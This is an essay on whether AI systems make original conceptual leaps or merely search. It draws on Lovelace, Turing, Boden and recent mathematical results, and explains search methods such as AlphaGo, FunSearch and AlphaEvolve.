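# Whether AI Can Make Original Conceptual Leaps That Search Would Not Find

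## The question and the systems it concerns

Artificial intelligence systems now prove theorems, write software and propose hypotheses for scientists to test. People disagree about whether these systems ever make conceptual leaps. A conceptual leap is a new idea that changes how people understand a problem, such as a link between distant fields, a new method or a new framework. Some think the systems only search, generating and testing candidates from a set of possibilities that already contained whatever they find. Others think a good enough search does reach conceptual leaps, and that human discoverers may be doing something similar. Most of the argument concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, using a large share of what people have written.

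The question is usually put the way Dwarkesh Patel put it in August 2023 on his interview show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. He asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why models with nearly all of human knowledge in memory had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries, partly because the models were not yet skilled enough, and he expected their skill to grow with scale. He said he had no real answer for why their vast knowledge did not already give them an edge.

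The question reached a wider audience in February 2025 through *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The post added that Patel had received no good answers. Its author had joked in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but was less sure by 2025. Patel repeated the point in April 2025, and METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes his remark as typical of the time.

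The question rests on an argument that models know far more than any person, that a person who knew that much would keep finding new connections, and that models had found none, so they must lack something people have. The claim about what such a person would do is the weakest part, since nobody has ever known that much. Still, the lack of discoveries was odd enough to need explaining. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed that models were missing a process. Engineers freeze a model after training, so it cannot learn from its own attempts, and it does nothing between requests, whereas a human researcher keeps thinking in the shower and in bed. Gwern guessed that imitating this idle thinking might make a model up to twenty times as expensive to run, a price few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

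In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians soon pointed out that it had found solutions that were already published. By January 2026 two British mathematicians had used GPT-5 to solve an Erdős problem that was still open, but in The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?* the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the methods were widely known. He compared the system to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the Erdős problems, said he would be surprised if AI soon produced ideas that humans could not.

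In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

AI clearly does find new results, so the dispute is now about what kind of ideas they contain. In the *Grant Sanderson* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, recorded after the unit distance result, Patel admitted to Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, that he was "totally moving the goalpost". His new tests were whether an AI can pose interesting problems and whether it can invent new kinds of objects or concepts that create or unify fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt made a similar distinction. In the conversation *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), he said models were good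 at combining known techniques and searching enormous spaces but weak at building theories and picking the right questions. This was about a week before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so he was judging the models of last summer.

### Lovelace and Turing

The suspicion that a machine only returns what people put into it is about as old as the idea of a general-purpose computer. In the 1830s the English inventor Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never built. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about it and added long notes. In the last note she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, including follow a mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate new truths.

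Her notes are less dismissive than that line sounds on its own. She was warning readers against both exaggerated hopes and the disappointment that tends to follow. She expected that putting mathematics into a form the Engine could handle would give new insight into the mathematics, and so help science indirectly. She also observed that people could make up arbitrary laws for series and use the Engine to get results that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for. She considered this little more than a philosophical amusement, but it is a fair early description of automated search.

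Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science, answered Lovelace a century later. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machine in front of her and that her evidence did not extend to every possible machine. He also noted that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, in principle the Engine could have done so too.

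He then took up two looser versions of the objection. Against the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teachers or come from following well-known general principles. His question shows that people who demand originality of a machine could not be sure they meet that standard themselves, though it does not show that machines are original. Much of the modern debate still follows this line of argument.

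Turing answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he calculated hastily. He knew that critics would credit the surprise to a creative act in his own mind, and he replied that finding something surprising takes such an act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. That reply is weaker than his diagnosis of the mistake behind the objection, since a long multiplication can surprise someone and nobody calls the product a leap. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences. But working out consequences takes effort, and the results can be news to everyone.

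Turing also asked what a more inventive machine would look like. He suggested that most minds are like a pile of uranium below critical size, in which a stray neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away. An idea from outside produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few minds are above critical size, and in them one idea can set off a whole theory. Turing left open whether anyone could build a machine like that, but he sketched how one might learn. Its teachers would start with a simple "child" program and educate it, partly with rewards and punishments, and would often have little idea what was going on inside it. He remarked that it sounds strange to say such a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

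### How the systems work

Turing observed that if a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives is limited to roughly the number of those signals, so learning a poem would be very slow and painful. The pupil also needs a richer source of information, which for language models is text.

Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers, and a vast amount of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training thus lowers the average penalty, where the penalty for each token is −log p(next token | the text so far). With natural logarithms, the penalty is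 about 0.7 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

Amodei argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that learning to predict the next word can teach a model more than it might seem to. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to get the sum right. If a story has Mary put an object in a room and Chuck remove it while she is away, the model has to keep track of what Mary knows to predict what she will think when she returns. Good prediction therefore requires a good deal of arithmetic, factual knowledge and everyday psychology.

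In a 2026 conversation with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson worried that prediction favours likely things, while a link between two distant fields is by its nature an unlikely thing to write next. Patel answered that the tasks in training matter more than the fact that the model works by prediction. He said that if engineers give a model problems it can solve only by connecting two fields, it will learn to connect them.

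Further training, which researchers call reinforcement learning, does that. The model tries a problem many times, writing out its working, and an automatic check grades each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a program against tests. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. According to The Star, companies began training their systems this way around the middle of 2024, and these models can spend hours on one problem.

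The difference matters for originality because text prediction pulls a model towards what people have written, whereas reward pulls it towards whatever passes the check, including steps that no one has written down. Patel adds that a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable, since the method needs a great many attempts from the same starting point. Mathematics and programming allow this, but running a new business does not.

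A trained model answers a question one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The same question can therefore produce a different answer each time, and researchers use this by sampling, which means collecting many answers and keeping the best. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%.

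The formula flatters the method a little. Attempts by one model tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent, and if p is zero no number of attempts will help. Turing had noticed the value of chance here too. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, he suggested, one can try numbers in order or pick them at random, and random picking avoids getting stuck in a long stretch with no solutions. (The answer is 81.)

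A search also needs someone or something to recognise a good answer. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Ernest Ryu describes doing this himself in October 2025. He wanted to know whether a method that Yurii Nesterov devised in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function always settles at that point. ChatGPT repeatedly gave him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu saved the sound steps, fed them back, and had a proof of a simplified version after about twelve hours of work over three days. He had the full result a few days later. The model was the generator, which proposes candidates, and Ryu was the evaluator, which judges them, and it is hard to say which of them the idea came from.

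An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to run code or search papers, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. An agent can thus test a guess, find that it fails and try something else. A team of agents can divide a problem between them or start from different assumptions. As Patel understands it, the unit distance conjecture stood for so long partly because mathematicians believed it and mostly tried to prove it. Half of a team of agents can be told to disprove a statement while the other half tries to prove it.

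Lean does the evaluator's work for mathematical proofs. It is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a statement and its proof as code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told The Peterman Post that several independent programs can check such a proof. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that each step has to follow from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Mathematicians keep adding definitions and theorems to a shared Lean library, so later proofs can build on them.

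According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checkers. Those checks settled whether the proof is correct, but they do not measure novelty, and people have to read and understand the proof to find out what ideas it contains.

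### Three questions still in dispute

People who argue about AI and originality often mean different things by a leap. Sanderson, speaking before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, imagined two ways someone might prove it. One was to follow up a resemblance between the hypothesis and the mathematics of atomic nuclei, which the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson had noticed in conversation. The other was to build a new body of theory, as mathematicians did over centuries before they could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He expected language models to be good at spotting resemblances but thought that building theory would take a different level of intelligence. Whether both count as leaps is partly a matter of definition, and the definition a sceptic chooses can decide the argument before anyone looks at the evidence.

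Another question is whether search can reach a conceptual leap, however one defines it. The best-known argument that it cannot is that ideas combine in too many ways for any machine to try them all. Evaluation may also be a problem, because recognizing a good idea can take too long to provide a reward during training. The French Academy rejected the papers in which Évariste Galois was working towards group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and mathematicians took most of a century to agree on how good the idea was.

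An argument that machines cannot make conceptual leaps may also show that people cannot, since human mathematicians have finite brains and finite time and face the same number of combinations. One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that a computer could carry out human thought, as the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have done. Anyone who does not deny this has to explain how people get through the combinations and why a machine could not do the same.

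## What counts as an original conceptual leap

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is new and valuable. They require value because anyone can type a string of letters that nobody has typed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) calls this the standard definition, and philosophers mostly argue about what to add to it.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden adds that the idea has to be surprising. She also separates two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to come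 up with it. Boden would give her less credit if an adult had steered the conversation and supplied the ingredients of the comparison.

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and both inventions were creative because neither man copied the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner bases her account of originality on this point. For her, an original idea is one that its maker did not copy, even if someone else had it first.

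Judging originality by whether the thinker copied the idea works well for people but badly for language models, because any published idea may have been in a model's training text and outsiders can rarely find out. In practice, people therefore hold models to the historical standard, accepting that a model did not copy an idea only when there was nobody to copy it from. A model that reinvents a known theorem usually gets no credit, although a student would.

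Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The other two depend on what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking such as chess, the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. The rules of a space determine which ideas are possible in it. Exploratory creativity finds something the rules already allowed, and Boden compares it to turning down a side road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Her examples include Arnold Schoenberg, who wrote music that no longer had to end in the key it started in.

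Critics of AI tend to accept that it is capable of combinational and exploratory creativity, but not transformational creativity. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for getting models to propose research ideas and finds transformational creativity "still elusive". *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) argues that agents cannot achieve it because they choose each step using a model of what people have already written. Inventing a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry would count, according to the paper.

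Boden was more generous, and her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) argued that AI can model all three kinds. Her examples of transformation are modest, such as "evolutionary" graphics programs that randomly change their own rules while a person picks the most pleasing pictures to breed from. Much of the disagreement is about whose rules have to change. A graphics program can transform its own conceptual space without changing anyone else's, whereas Franceschelli and Musolesi want a change in one that people share. Boden also thought it was easier to make the transformations than to state human values clearly enough for a program to tell which results were good.

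The novelist and journalist Arthur Koestler had a narrower idea of what makes a combination creative, which he called bisociation. The Marginalian's *How Creativity in Humor, Art, and Science Works* (2013) reprints passages from his 1964 book that define it as perceiving something in "two self-consistent but habitually incompatible frames of reference". Ordinary association stays within one frame. Koestler proposed to measure an achievement by how independent its parts were before they were combined. Electricity and magnetism, for instance, were separate subjects until physicists merged them and their laws. He also noticed that such a merger looks obvious afterwards, because people who have learnt the joined idea find it hard to imagine the parts as separate.

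The biologist Peter Medawar thought Koestler's theory was full of difficulties that Koestler neither pointed out openly nor tried to work out. For example, it is hard to see how anyone would measure the distance between two frames. The theory can still be applied to a machine's idea even when nobody knows how the machine reached it, because whether two frames were independent depends on what was known at the time.

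### A ladder of leaps

Conceptual leaps can be ranked by how much other people can do with them, regardless of difficulty. The smallest is a link between existing ideas from fields that had little to do with each other. A larger leap is a new method that works on problems other than the one it was made for. The largest is a new framework, a set of concepts that lets people state questions they could not state before. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture applied algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane, so it is a link, however hard it was to find.

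*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme to sort discoveries in physics by what they deliver. Category A holds new solutions and capabilities. Category B holds new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Category C holds new mathematical frameworks and principles, such as calculus or general relativity. For AI's contributions, the paper lists protein folding and weather prediction in Category A, a formula for the concentration of dark matter in Category B, and a question mark in Category C.

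The two schemes agree at the top but differ lower down. In 1931 Hans Bethe worked out the behaviour of a chain of interacting magnetic atoms by guessing the form of the answer and then forcing the guess to be consistent. Shalyt and colleagues put this in Category A because it solved a particular problem. Physicists have since used the same guess on many other problems, so on the ladder it is a method. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of folded proteins, is a great success in Category A but has no place on the ladder, because it doesn't give biologists a new idea about why proteins fold as they do.

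Shalyt and colleagues attribute the question mark to the difficulty of judging new ideas, not to a lack of originality. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", they write, and the harder task is to estimate which new idea will be worth the effort. They think the best physicists have a gut feeling for this but seldom write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Boden made much the same point in her remark about values, that new ideas are easier to generate than to evaluate.

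### Four human leaps taken apart

A ladder like this should be able to place the leaps that nearly everyone agrees on. Listing the ingredients of each also helps show how much of a leap is left.

Koestler's favourite case was Darwin. *The Act of Creation* sets out how much was already available when Darwin opened his first notebook on species in 1837. Buffon, Lamarck and Darwin's own grandfather had all argued that species change. Darwin conceded in an unpublished draft preface that there was "scarcely any novelty in my theory". In 1837 he still lacked a convincing cause for the change. In the autumn of 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that people multiply faster than their food supply, so hunger and disease keep their numbers down. Darwin knew that breeders change a stock by choosing which animals reproduce, and he saw that in nature scarcity would determine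 which ones did.

Thagard (1997), a philosopher who studies scientific discovery, lists natural selection among the important conceptual combinations in science. The step looks short with the parts laid out, but only a handful of Malthus's many readers saw the idea in his famous essay. Alfred Russel Wallace reached it independently twenty years after Darwin, also with Malthus in mind. The parts were also far apart by Koestler's measure, since Malthus was writing about human poverty and meant to dampen hopes of social progress. Darwin formed the idea by linking others, and biologists later made it the framework of their whole subject. It therefore counts as a framework on the ladder, but nobody could have placed it there in 1838, when it existed only in a notebook.

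Imaginary numbers are harder to take apart. In 1545 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 40. The usual rule gives 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. These do have the right sum and product, but no ordinary number has a negative square, and Cardano thought the result useless. Rafael Bombelli found a use for such numbers in 1572. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the plain solution x = 4, but the formula for equations of this kind gives

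x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Bombelli worked out that (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121. So the cube roots of 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121 are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. The impossible parts cancel, and the sum is 4.

The formula, the square root sign and the rules of arithmetic were all old, and Bombelli did not join two fields. He kept applying the rules to something they excluded and found that they still gave the right answer. If this counts as combining old rules with a new case, it is hard to think of anything that is not a combination. Mathematicians took another two centuries to get comfortable with these numbers, helped by a few who, around 1800, drew them as points on a plane.

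Dmitri Mendeleev built his periodic table of 1869 from the atomic weights and properties of the sixty-three known elements, which any chemist could have looked up. When the elements are listed by weight, similar properties recur. John Newlands had noticed this a few years earlier, and when he presented it to the Chemical Society in London, a member asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. Mendeleev trusted the pattern more than the data. He left gaps for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties, and he put tellurium before iodine even though tellurium is heavier. By 1886 chemists had discovered three of the missing elements.

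Sorting sixty-three elements is a tiny search. The leap, if there was one, was deciding that a pattern with gaps was better than a complete list that made less sense. The periodic table is hard to place on the ladder because it is a law, which would put it in Category B, but it became something like a framework only as chemists organised their subject around it.

Boden's standard example of transformation is non-Euclidean geometry. One of Euclid's five axioms amounts to saying that through a point off a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the first. In 1829 Nikolai Lobachevsky assumed there was more than one and worked out the geometry that follows. He kept Euclid's other axioms and negated this one, so a program that negated each axiom in turn would have reached his starting point within five tries. Girolamo Saccheri had already negated the same axiom in 1733, hoping to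 find a contradiction. He proved many theorems of the new geometry but rejected it as repugnant to the nature of a straight line.

Saccheri had derived these strange theorems but misjudged them, and Lobachevsky accepted that they described a geometry. This is a problem for the idea that no search could reach a transformation, because the textbook example requires negating only one of Euclid's postulates. A sceptic can answer that Euclid had written his rules down. When August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring, he broke with the assumption that chains of atoms are open at the ends, and someone has to notice an assumption like that before anyone can drop it.

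Each of these ideas built on earlier ones, which seems to be usual. The psychologist Simonton (2021) reports in *Scientific Creativity* that Thagard later analyzed 100 major discoveries and 100 major inventions and found that every one was a combination. Simonton says the same of discoveries that Boden would call transformational, such as special relativity.

A score of 200 out of 200 should raise some doubt about the test, because if Bombelli's step counts as a combination, it is unclear what would not. But the finding refutes the popular argument that an AI result cannot be a leap if it combines known ideas. The theory of natural selection combined known ideas too, so a sceptic has to say which combinations count as leaps.

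Simonton tries to do this with a formula. He gives a combination three numbers between 0 and 1, where p is the probability that the scientist would have produced it straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how far the scientist knew beforehand that it would work. Its creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. An ingenious perpetual motion machine scores zero because it does not work. The formula explains why creative ideas are rare, since a low value on any one factor makes the whole product low. But it does not distinguish a leap from a lucky search. A program that draws one molecule at random out of a million and finds a working drug would score almost 1. The formula omits how far apart the combined parts were and what the idea made possible, which are the differences between Darwin's combination and the lucky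 molecule.

### Checking that an idea is new

Even with an agreed definition, someone still has to check whether a particular idea is new. That check can easily go wrong, as it did with the Erdős announcement of October 2025.

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the website that lists Erdős's problems when problem 339 struck him as too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. ChatGPT had done a useful literature search, but an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems.

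The word "open" caused the trouble. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that it meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. The answers were missing from his website, but the model had found them in other people's papers, so they were not original by Kronfeldner's standard.

Lost solutions are common. By early 2026, AI tools had helped get about a hundred Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches of this kind. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without the paper's author knowing. Few of the problems have wider consequences, so a solution can easily go unnoticed.

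Even people who check for existing solutions can miss one. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten problems from their finished but unpublished work. They first tried the problems on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. Someone soon found a partial proof of one problem online. Martin Hairer, the Fields medalist who set the problem, had overlooked the proof on his own website, and the Wayback Machine had kept a copy.

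Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that claims of discovery by language models fail Karl Popper's test for science, that evidence could in principle prove a claim wrong. Outsiders cannot search the training data, and even if they could, they might miss the idea because it appears in other words or another language. Companies keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Scientists seldom publish their full conversations with a model, so readers cannot tell who supplied the idea. Failed attempts go unreported, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved in the same time without AI. Mossel asks companies and researchers to publish the training method, the data with a tool for searching it, the model and every transcript.

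These complaints apply to different claims. Unreported failures matter a great deal for estimating how often a model succeeds, but a new theorem is still new if the model failed a thousand times before proving it. The objection about training data is strong for an obscure problem but weak for a famous one. Mathematicians searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and nobody seriously thinks that one was sitting unnoticed in the training data, though some of the smaller steps might have been.

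The missing transcripts are the most serious gap in the evidence about whose idea it was. Ernest Ryu's finished proof about Nesterov's method doesn't show which steps came from him and which from ChatGPT. Historians want the same kind of record for people. Darwin wrote in a draft preface that he had reached his ideas independently and read his predecessors afterwards, but Koestler points out that Darwin's notebooks prove he had read Lamarck before he formulated his theory.

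The leading companies do not publish their training data, so by Mossel's standard it is not yet scientific to claim either that a model discovered something or that it only repeated something it had read. One way around this problem is a held-out discovery test, in which researchers give a model only what people knew before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, tackles a smaller question. He wants to know when a system has really discovered that two things studied separately are the same object, which he calls identity abduction. He sets four conditions:

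- Nobody supplied the correspondence in the prompt or the surrounding context.
- The system states it as an explicit mapping between named objects, and not as a resemblance.
- It has at least one consequence that others can verify independently.
- The checking comes after the guess.

The most important requirement is an explicit mapping, because a single mismatch refutes a claim of identity, whereas an analogy can remain suggestive indefinitely.

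In Farmer's example, from a review session in July 2026, someone gave Claude Fable 5 a diagram from a theory of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion left by a passing gravitational wave. They asked Claude to search the web for similar-looking images and check the sources for ideas that might improve the theory. Claude noticed that one panel followed a drawing convention from a different field, the study of how intervening matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. It proposed that the two theories had the same central mathematics.

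The proposal passed its first checks. Both theories deal with patterns on a sphere, which mathematicians split into components numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where ℓ = 0 is uniform and higher numbers have finer detail. In both, the central operation multiplies component ℓ by (ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2), apart from a constant factor, so it removes the components ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1. The technique that astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies also recovered a simulated gravitational-wave source almost perfectly.

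Farmer acknowledges that the initial checks came from the same workflow as the guess, and that a person had the idea of looking for similar pictures. On novelty, he says only that he and the model did not find the correspondence in their search. He adds that novelty does not matter to his argument, which is that the model recognised the match. But his first condition covers only the prompt and its context. If the correspondence appeared in the training text, the model may have remembered it, and Mossel argues that outsiders cannot rule this out. Farmer's conditions are also designed for links between things. Natural selection would not meet them because Darwin was not claiming that two things were identical.

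### How the standard has moved

In August 2025, Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* proposed a final test of creativity that it presented as undeniable. A machine would be creative if it solved, without human guidance, an open mathematical problem that had resisted extensive human effort. The article gave four examples of suitable problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and said sceptics would have to concede if a machine passed the test.

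The Riemann hypothesis was settled fifteen months later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician, worked with Claude, so a sceptic can still point to the words "without human guidance". The article's own examples of human creativity are harder for the sceptic to answer. One is Hannah Cairo, who at seventeen disproved a conjecture that had stood for forty years. OpenAI's model also disproved a long-standing conjecture, the unit distance conjecture, which was eighty years old.

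*What Is Creativity?*, which Federico Aschieri wrote in 2026 after AI had settled three long-standing conjectures, distinguishes analytic from synthetic intelligence. Analytic intelligence solves problems with ingredients already in the premises, the conclusion or the known techniques. Synthetic intelligence makes new concepts that are general and worthwhile in their own right. Aschieri had earlier called the two "mechanical" and "creative", crediting AI with the first and reserving the second for humans, but he came to feel that "mechanical" sounded dismissive. He thinks AI now has plenty of analytic intelligence but has not shown synthetic intelligence. He notes, for example, that mathematicians already knew of the connection between geometry and number theory that the unit distance disproof used.

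It is sometimes reasonable to raise the standard after a machine has met it, even though this looks like cheating. People chose old open problems as a test because they assumed that only deep insight could solve them. If a model solves one by adapting known techniques, the problem may have needed less insight than everyone thought. The same reasoning applies to people who solve such problems, and Aschieri accepts this, saying that many mathematicians have made successful careers out of analytic skill.

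Aschieri does not require new concepts to owe nothing to the past. His own example of a new framework is linear algebra, which mathematicians put together over two centuries, from Leibniz's coefficient tables to the modern definition of a vector space. A reader replied under his essay that if true intelligence had to produce concepts owing nothing to the past, humans would not have it either, and pointed out that Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with machinery Richard Hamilton had built. This is a good answer to anyone who does demand ideas from nowhere.

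The example is a problem for Aschieri's deadline, since he expects to know by the end of 2027 whether AI can create important new concepts. Hermann Grassmann published much of what became linear algebra in 1844, but mathematicians ignored it until Giuseppe Peano took it up in 1888, so Grassmann would have failed a test like Aschieri's for more than forty years.

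## What search is and what lies beyond its reach

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and thought creative thinking was an especially difficult kind of problem solving. In *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1958) they listed four marks of such thinking. The product is new and valuable, the thinker has to modify or reject accepted ideas, the work takes great persistence, and the problem is so vague at first that formulating it is part of the job. They pictured the solver as someone in a maze of possible steps, most of which lead nowhere.

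A search in this sense has a search space, the set of all candidates it could in principle produce. Like Ryu's work with ChatGPT, it has a generator and an evaluator. It also tries candidates in some order, which usually determines whether it finishes in a practical amount of time. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, the Logic Theorist, looked for chains of permitted steps linking a theorem to the axioms of logic, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They compared it with a procedure that generates every possible proof in turn, which they called the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who would eventually type every book in the museum. That procedure would eventually prove all 52 theorems, but it would take too long to be practical.

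The British Museum algorithm is a blind search because it tries possibilities in an order that doesn't depend on the problem. A heuristic search follows rules of thumb that people wrote into the program, such as working backwards from the theorem. A learned search gets its rules of thumb from training. Heuristic and learned searches are both guided.

Suppose a proof takes 8 steps and there are 1,000 possible steps at each stage. A blind search faces 1,000⁸ = 10²⁴ paths, which would take a computer about 32 million years at a billion paths a second. Now suppose a guide ranks the steps and always places the right one in its top 5. That leaves 5⁸ = 390,625 paths, which the same computer can check in less than a thousandth of a second. The guide doesn't have to single out the right step, but its rankings have to be reliable. If the right step is in the top 5 only nine times in ten, the chance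 that the search still includes the whole proof is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

The evaluator can reduce search just as much. Simon later described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can only try the handle would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500 turns. Lean gives similar feedback when it accepts one step of a proof, although an accepted step may still lead nowhere. A half-finished theory usually provides no such feedback.

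### AlphaGo, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, so no program can examine every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, used two neural networks to narrow the search. Engineers trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict where a human would play. They then had a copy improve by playing against itself, and used those games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

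During a match the program grew a tree of possible continuations, passing down it many times. At each position on the way it chose the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of the passes that have tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of passes through the position, n is the number of those that tried the move, and c is a constant. At the end of each pass, the program judged the new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then updated Q for each move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

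AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so odd that commentators first took it for a mistake. The policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Under the formula, the search can still choose such a move. With c = 5 and 100,000 passes, the second term grows to about 0.16 for an untried move with P = 0.0001, while it shrinks to about 0.01 for a favourite with P = 0.4 that has already had 60,000 passes. In an evenly balanced position, where Q is near zero, that difference is enough for the search to try the unlikely move, and good results then raise its Q.

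Sanderson worried that prediction favours likely things, and AlphaGo's policy network did favour them. The search corrected this by looking at what would happen next. Lee did something similar in the fourth game, which he won with a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so every simulated game ended in a definite result, and few scientific ideas can be checked that way.

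In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi.

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) searched through computer programs instead of moves. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. Take a grid with three positions along each of n axes and choose as many points as possible with no three in a line, where lines may wrap round the edges. With eight axes there are 6,561 points and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ ways to choose some of them. The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line. They left the rule that sets the priorities for the system to find, and it did so in a loop:

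1. The system picks two high-scoring earlier versions of the rule from a database.
2. A language model reads both and writes a new version.
3. The computer runs the new version and counts the points in the resulting set.
4. Versions that work go into the database, and versions that crash go in the bin.

The database kept several separate populations. The system periodically wiped out the worst half of them and restarted each from a good rule in a surviving one, so that a single early success did not take over. After millions of attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, where the previous best was 496. Many of the language model's proposals were useless, but they did no harm because the evaluator discarded them. Since the answer was a short program, mathematicians could read it and see how the set was built.

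AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, applied the same loop to whole programs with much stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. The researchers also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer on about three quarters and beat it on about a fifth. A person still had to choose each problem and write the program that scored the answers.

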